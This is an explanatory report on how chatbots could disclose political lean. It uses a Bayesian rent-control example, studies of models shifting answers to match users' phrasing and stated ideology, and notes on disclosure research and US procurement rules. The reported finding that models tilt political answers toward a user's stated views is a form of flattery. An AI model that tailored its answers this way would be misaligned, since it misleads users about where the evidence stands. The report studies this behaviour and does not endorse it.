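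## What should a disclosure of lean say, and what could it cost?

A notice that makes people rely less on a chatbot's slanted answers may also make them rely less on its fair ones. Someone who ignores every answer avoids the slant but learns nothing from the chatbot. A good disclosure should lead to warranted reliance, where people rely on an answer as far as its accuracy and balance justify. Whether it can do this depends largely on whether it states which way the chatbot leans.

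### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a reader wants to know what share of her city's tenants would benefit from rent control. Her best guess is 50%, with a variance (average squared error) of 100, so she expects to be off by roughly 10 points. An assistant tells her the share is 70%. Its random errors also have a variance of 100, so apart from any lean, its answer is as reliable as her guess.

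If both kinds of error follow a bell curve, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of new evidence, gives her new estimate:

new estimate = 50 + w × (answer − expected lean − 50)

Here w is the weight she gives the answer. It shrinks as she becomes less sure how far the answer leans:

w = 100 ÷ (100 + 100 + variance of the lean)

A reader who assumes the assistant has no lean gives its answer of 70 a weight of one half and moves her estimate from 50 to 60. If she learns from a disclosure that the assistant overstates the share by 10 points on average, she treats the 70 as a 60 and moves only to 55.

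A disclosure may instead state that answers can lean, without giving the direction. She then expects a lean of zero on average, because it could go either way, but she is less sure what the answer means. If the possible lean has a variance of 200, the weight she gives the answer falls to one quarter, and she again moves to 55.

| What the reader assumes | Estimate after an answer of 70 | Estimate after an answer of 30 |
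|---|---|---|
| No lean | 60 | 40 |
| A lean of +10 | 55 | 35 |
| A possible lean, direction unknown | 55 | 45 |

The two disclosures look equally effective when the assistant answers 70, but they differ when it answers 30. The reader who knows about the lean of +10 treats the 30 as a 20 and moves to 35, further than she would have moved without any disclosure. The reader with the general warning moves only to 45.

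The directional disclosure makes an answer against the lean more convincing, just as people take notice when a tenants' union admits that rent control has failed somewhere. A source that tends to exaggerate the benefits of a policy but reports a low figure probably has strong evidence for it. The general warning can't have this effect because the reader doesn't know which answers go against the lean, so it halves the influence of all of them.

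People may not reason this way. DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment probably included some relevant cases, such as a Republican who read that ChatGPT leaned left and then received an argument from it against rent control, but too few on each topic to show whether the warning made such arguments more convincing.

### When caution makes readers less accurate

For the same example, the next table gives the average squared error of the reader's final estimate after each disclosure, so lower numbers mean greater accuracy. It assumes that she has judged her own uncertainty correctly.

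| What the reader does | Answers don't lean | Answers lean by +10 | Answers lean by −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the assistant | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Assumes no lean | 50 | 75 | 75 |
| Corrects for a lean of +10 | 75 | 50 | 150 |
| Allows for a lean in either direction | 62.5 | 68.75 | 68.75 |

Even a reader who wrongly believes the assistant is impartial does better than one who ignores it (75 against 100). She trusts it too much, but its answers still contain useful information. A correct directional disclosure makes her as accurate as she would be if the assistant had no lean.

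The general warning improves accuracy a little when answers lean by 10 points and reduces it when they don't. With these numbers, it improves average accuracy only if more than two thirds of answers lean that far. If the leaning answers were off by 20 points, the warning would improve average accuracy once just over one in six answers leaned. A general warning therefore makes more sense for an assistant that sometimes leans heavily than for one that often leans slightly.

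A directional disclosure has a different risk, because if it names the wrong side, the reader corrects in the wrong direction and ends up less accurate than if she had never asked (150 against 100). A warning can also make people less accurate by leading them to resist a correct answer. DiGiuseppe and Robison's directional warnings, for example, made ChatGPT's corrections of economic misconceptions less effective.

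Political answers are also harder to correct than percentages. If an answer about abortion leaves out one side's best argument, a reader can't recover it by adjusting a number. On questions of value, there may be no true figure for her to estimate. Disclosing which way the assistant leans can still help her know whose arguments to look for, but she has to find them elsewhere.

### A lean that depends on who is asking

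A label such as "leans left" implies that a model leans the same way for everyone. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested this with POLI-SHIFT, a set of questions on ten contentious topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. They put the questions to ten language models and scored each answer's position on a five-point scale.

Some questions came in pairs that asked the same thing in each side's vocabulary, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". All ten models shifted towards the side whose words the question used, by an average of 0.74 points between the two versions. For the seven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, changing the words switched which side the model supported in 16.9% of pairs.

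The three closed models switched sides in 4.2% of pairs, mostly because of OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. It switched in 20.9% of multiple-choice pairs, whereas Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in at most 0.9%. When the closed models answered in their own words, as assistants normally do, the rate fell to 1.2%.

The reversal rates are less certain than the overall shift. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues used three AI judges to score the written answers, and the reversal rate for the open-weight models ranged from 7.8% to 20.5% depending on the judge. Loaded words can also change a question slightly, so a different answer isn't always a sign of inconsistency. For example, "illegal immigrants" draws attention to lawbreaking in a way that "undocumented migrants" doesn't.

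Assumptions built into a question had an average effect of 1.14 points, larger than the effect of vocabulary. For example, one immigration question might mention pressure on public services and another the contribution to economic growth. The two versions made different claims, so this figure partly reflects whether the models agreed with those assumptions.

The researchers also gave the models short biographies of the user. Models gave more liberal answers when told that the user was liberal than when told that the user was conservative. The gap was 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5, 0.68 for GPT-6 Luna and 1.48 for Qwen 3.6 27B, the most responsive model. The user's race, gender, age and education made much less difference.

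These shifts are large enough to matter for a label. Suppose a model leans a third of a point left of centre when it knows nothing about the user, and moves a third of a point toward whatever ideology the user states. A liberal would get answers with twice that lean, while a conservative would get answers with almost none. If the conservative trusted a "leans left" label and corrected for it, she would introduce an error.

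However, the biographies were more explicit than what a chatbot usually knows about a user, and the shift was much smaller in real accounts. The Princeton audit of 160 ChatGPT users before the 2026 midterms asked each question four times, twice with ChatGPT's memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. Asking twice under each setting showed how much the answers varied by chance. The AI judges rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side) without knowing which setting had produced it.

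CITP Blog reports that turning on memory moved answers towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations, which is less than a tenth of a point on the judges' scale. The researchers found no substantial differences in tone or sources, so a user who checked the links would have been unlikely to notice the shift. CITP Blog also describes a post-election repeat with 167 users, in which the shift was 0.08 standard deviations and no longer statistically significant (p = 0.07).

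The audit may miss some personalisation, because ChatGPT can often access a user's name and approximate location even with memory off. Its questions also had fixed wording, so it didn't test the effects of users' own vocabulary and assumptions, which were large in POLI-SHIFT. Both sets of results from Princeton are preliminary. Together, the two studies suggest that how users phrase their questions and what they reveal in the conversation are more likely than the app's memory to make a label for ChatGPT inaccurate.

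A disclosure could admit that the lean varies, but this makes it less useful. In the worked example, suppose the lean averages +10, with a variance of 100 between questions. The weight the reader gives an answer falls to one third, and an answer of 30 moves her estimate to 40, the same as without a disclosure. She no longer gives extra credit for an answer against the lean because she can't be sure that this one went against it.

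### Can disclosure make advice worse?

Researchers have studied similar problems with human advisers who have a financial interest in their advice. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually every policy on such conflicts of interest includes disclosure. But disclosure doesn't always protect the person receiving the advice.

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports experiments in which people estimated the value of coins in jars with help from advisers who had a better look at the jars. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were too high. Even when people knew about this conflict of interest, they didn't discount the advice enough. Disclosure also led the advisers to exaggerate more.

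The researchers give two reasons for the extra exaggeration. Advisers felt morally licensed to exaggerate once they had given fair warning, and they had a strategic reason to exaggerate if they expected people to discount their advice. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examined both mechanisms in further experiments.

Disclosure backfires when the advice gets worse by more than people correct for. If an adviser who normally overstates by 10 points overstates by 20 after disclosing, and the listener subtracts only 5, she is left with an error of 15 points instead of 10.

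Sunita Sah and colleagues later found that disclosure often reduced people's trust in the advice but increased the pressure they felt to follow it. A patient may worry, for example, that refusing a treatment will look like accusing the doctor of greed.

Much of this doesn't carry over to a language model. A banner on the screen can't lead the model to exaggerate, or change its answers at all, unless the company also puts the notice in the model's instructions. Users have less reason to worry about insulting a chatbot than about insulting a doctor. They can also get a second opinion from another assistant in seconds, though it may share the same lean. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025) compared four ways of measuring political preferences and found that most chatbots leaned left on all of them, to varying degrees.

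Moral licensing could still affect the people who build the model. A company that has told users about a lean may feel less obliged to reduce it. Publishing the size of the lean might have the opposite effect, since journalists and competitors could see whether it had grown. The experiments on individual advisers can't show which effect is more likely.

The finding that people discount too little may well apply to models. Cain and Banker (2020) argue in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that disclosure works best in laboratory experiments that make it unrealistically clear the adviser is lying on purpose. They think disclosed conflicts remain dangerous in medicine, where bias is often unintentional. A lean that comes from training text is closer to the bias of a well-meaning doctor than to a deliberate lie. A user may accept that the lean exists and still not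 see it in an answer that seems sincere. This fits the earlier finding that revealing a chatbot's intent to persuade halved its influence.

### What the US government requires

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), on 23 July 2025. The order covers only language models that federal agencies buy, and advises the government to be hesitant about regulating models in the private market. It requires the models it covers to be truthful and to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". The only ideological dogma it names is diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI).

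The order also prohibits developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's output, unless the user prompts those judgments or they are "readily accessible to the end user". A vendor can therefore supply a deliberately slanted model if it is open about the slant. Vendors can meet this requirement by disclosing documents such as evaluations or the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives its model.

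This rule against intentional slant doesn't clearly apply to a lean that nobody intended. A developer could comply in good faith and still sell a model that favours one side in debates about housing because of its training text.

In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies how to apply the order. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, requires them to ask every vendor for four things:

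- a policy on acceptable use
- a summary document about the model, its data or the wider system
- guidance for users
- a way for users to report outputs that break the order's principles

Agencies may ask for more where the planned use calls for it, including the methods and results of the vendor's own bias tests. One suggested method is to compare answers to matched pairs of political prompts. The guidance doesn't prescribe a test or set an acceptable level of lean, and it expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

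The General Services Administration (GSA), a central purchasing agency, tightened its draft contract clause between March and June 2026. The March draft required contractors to "make commercial efforts to ensure" that their systems followed the principles, while the June draft required them to ensure it, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. The June version would have been hard to satisfy because existing tests give conflicting results about which models are neutral.

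The version that took effect on 19 October requires only "reasonable efforts" to make a model respond factually and objectively, and drops the ban on embedding partisan judgments. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the government can still test models for bias and "unsolicited ideological content". Contractors must also report any change that materially increases bias within seven days. They can do this reliably only if they have measured the bias beforehand.

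The Pentagon issued its own guidance on 20 October, with template wording for contracts and for the documents that vendors must supply (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). Contractors have 15 business days to respond to a written notice about an output that may break the rules, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*.

Most of this information goes to purchasing officials. Neither the order nor the budget office's guidance requires an assistant to tell the public which side its answers tend to favour, or prevents it from saying "I have no opinions." But the bias tests could supply the evidence for a public label if agencies or vendors published them. Rozado calls for independent platforms to monitor political bias. This would also make companies less tempted to choose the test on which their models look best.

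### Three possible wordings

An assistant that answers a question about rent control could begin in any of these ways:

- "I don't have personal opinions."
- "I don't have personal opinions, but my answers may still favour one side."
- "In tests on housing questions, this model's answers gave more space to arguments for rent control than to arguments against it."

No published experiment appears to have compared them. The bare no-opinion claim gives the reader no information about the answer. If she takes it to mean that the answer is impartial, she will change her view too much when the answer is slanted, like the reader in the example who assumes no lean.

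Adding "my answers may still favour one side" cancels the implied neutrality. The statement is true of any model, so a company can safely use it without measuring anything, but users learn little from it. Its effect on reliance is hard to predict because, in the earlier experiments, some general warnings roughly halved a chatbot's influence and others had no detectable effect. If it did reduce reliance, it would do so for fair answers as well as slanted ones.

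The reader can learn which arguments she may be missing only from the wording based on tests, and other people can check its claim. The company would have to measure the lean topic by topic and repeat the tests whenever it changed the model. It would also have to test the product that people use, since the Convovo study got partisan recommendations through the API from models whose apps declined to give any. Because POLI-SHIFT found that phrasing matters, the tests should include questions phrased the way supporters and opponents of rent control would ask them.

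The example names a side of the housing dispute rather than a political party. This could matter because DiGiuseppe and Robison's party-based warnings seem to have stirred people's loyalties and led them to argue more with ChatGPT. A reader who learns that an answer may neglect the case against rent control has something specific to look for, whichever party she supports. A warning that "this assistant leans left" gives a conservative a reason to dismiss the whole answer and may make a liberal more comfortable with it.

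Party labels might also encourage people to choose a chatbot that agrees with them. Rozado warns that if chatbots come to have different political preferences, users could seek out those that reinforce their beliefs. Labels would make such chatbots easier to find. Choosing chatbots this way would harm society even if every label were accurate and every user corrected for the lean perfectly.

An assistant could also say what it will do instead of making a statement about its opinions. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) quotes ChatGPT telling a West Virginia voter, Adam Johnson, "I shouldn't try to manipulate your political views or tell you how to vote." ChatGPT then offered to compare candidates on criteria he chose. This reply is less likely than "I have no opinions" to suggest that nothing could bias the answer, although a user might still infer that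 the comparison will be fair.

Later in the conversation, ChatGPT gave Johnson a more useful disclosure. After listing Senator Shelley Moore Capito's positions on immigration, it said that less detailed material was available on those of her opponent, Rachel Fetty Anderson. Johnson could see where the comparison was thin and look for more information himself. A notice about one answer stays accurate when the company changes the model, and it doesn't depend on whether the model's average lean applies to a particular user.

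Assistants with web search could do this routinely by showing which candidates and issues they looked up. In the Convovo study, ChatGPT's model searched more often for Democratic candidates and sometimes overlooked their Republican opponents, according to IBTimes UK. A disclosure such as "I searched for the Democrat's record but not the Republican's" would have been more useful to users in judging that answer than any general statement about neutrality. Search disclosures wouldn't reveal a slant that came from training, though, because the search record would look balanced even if the answer wasn't.
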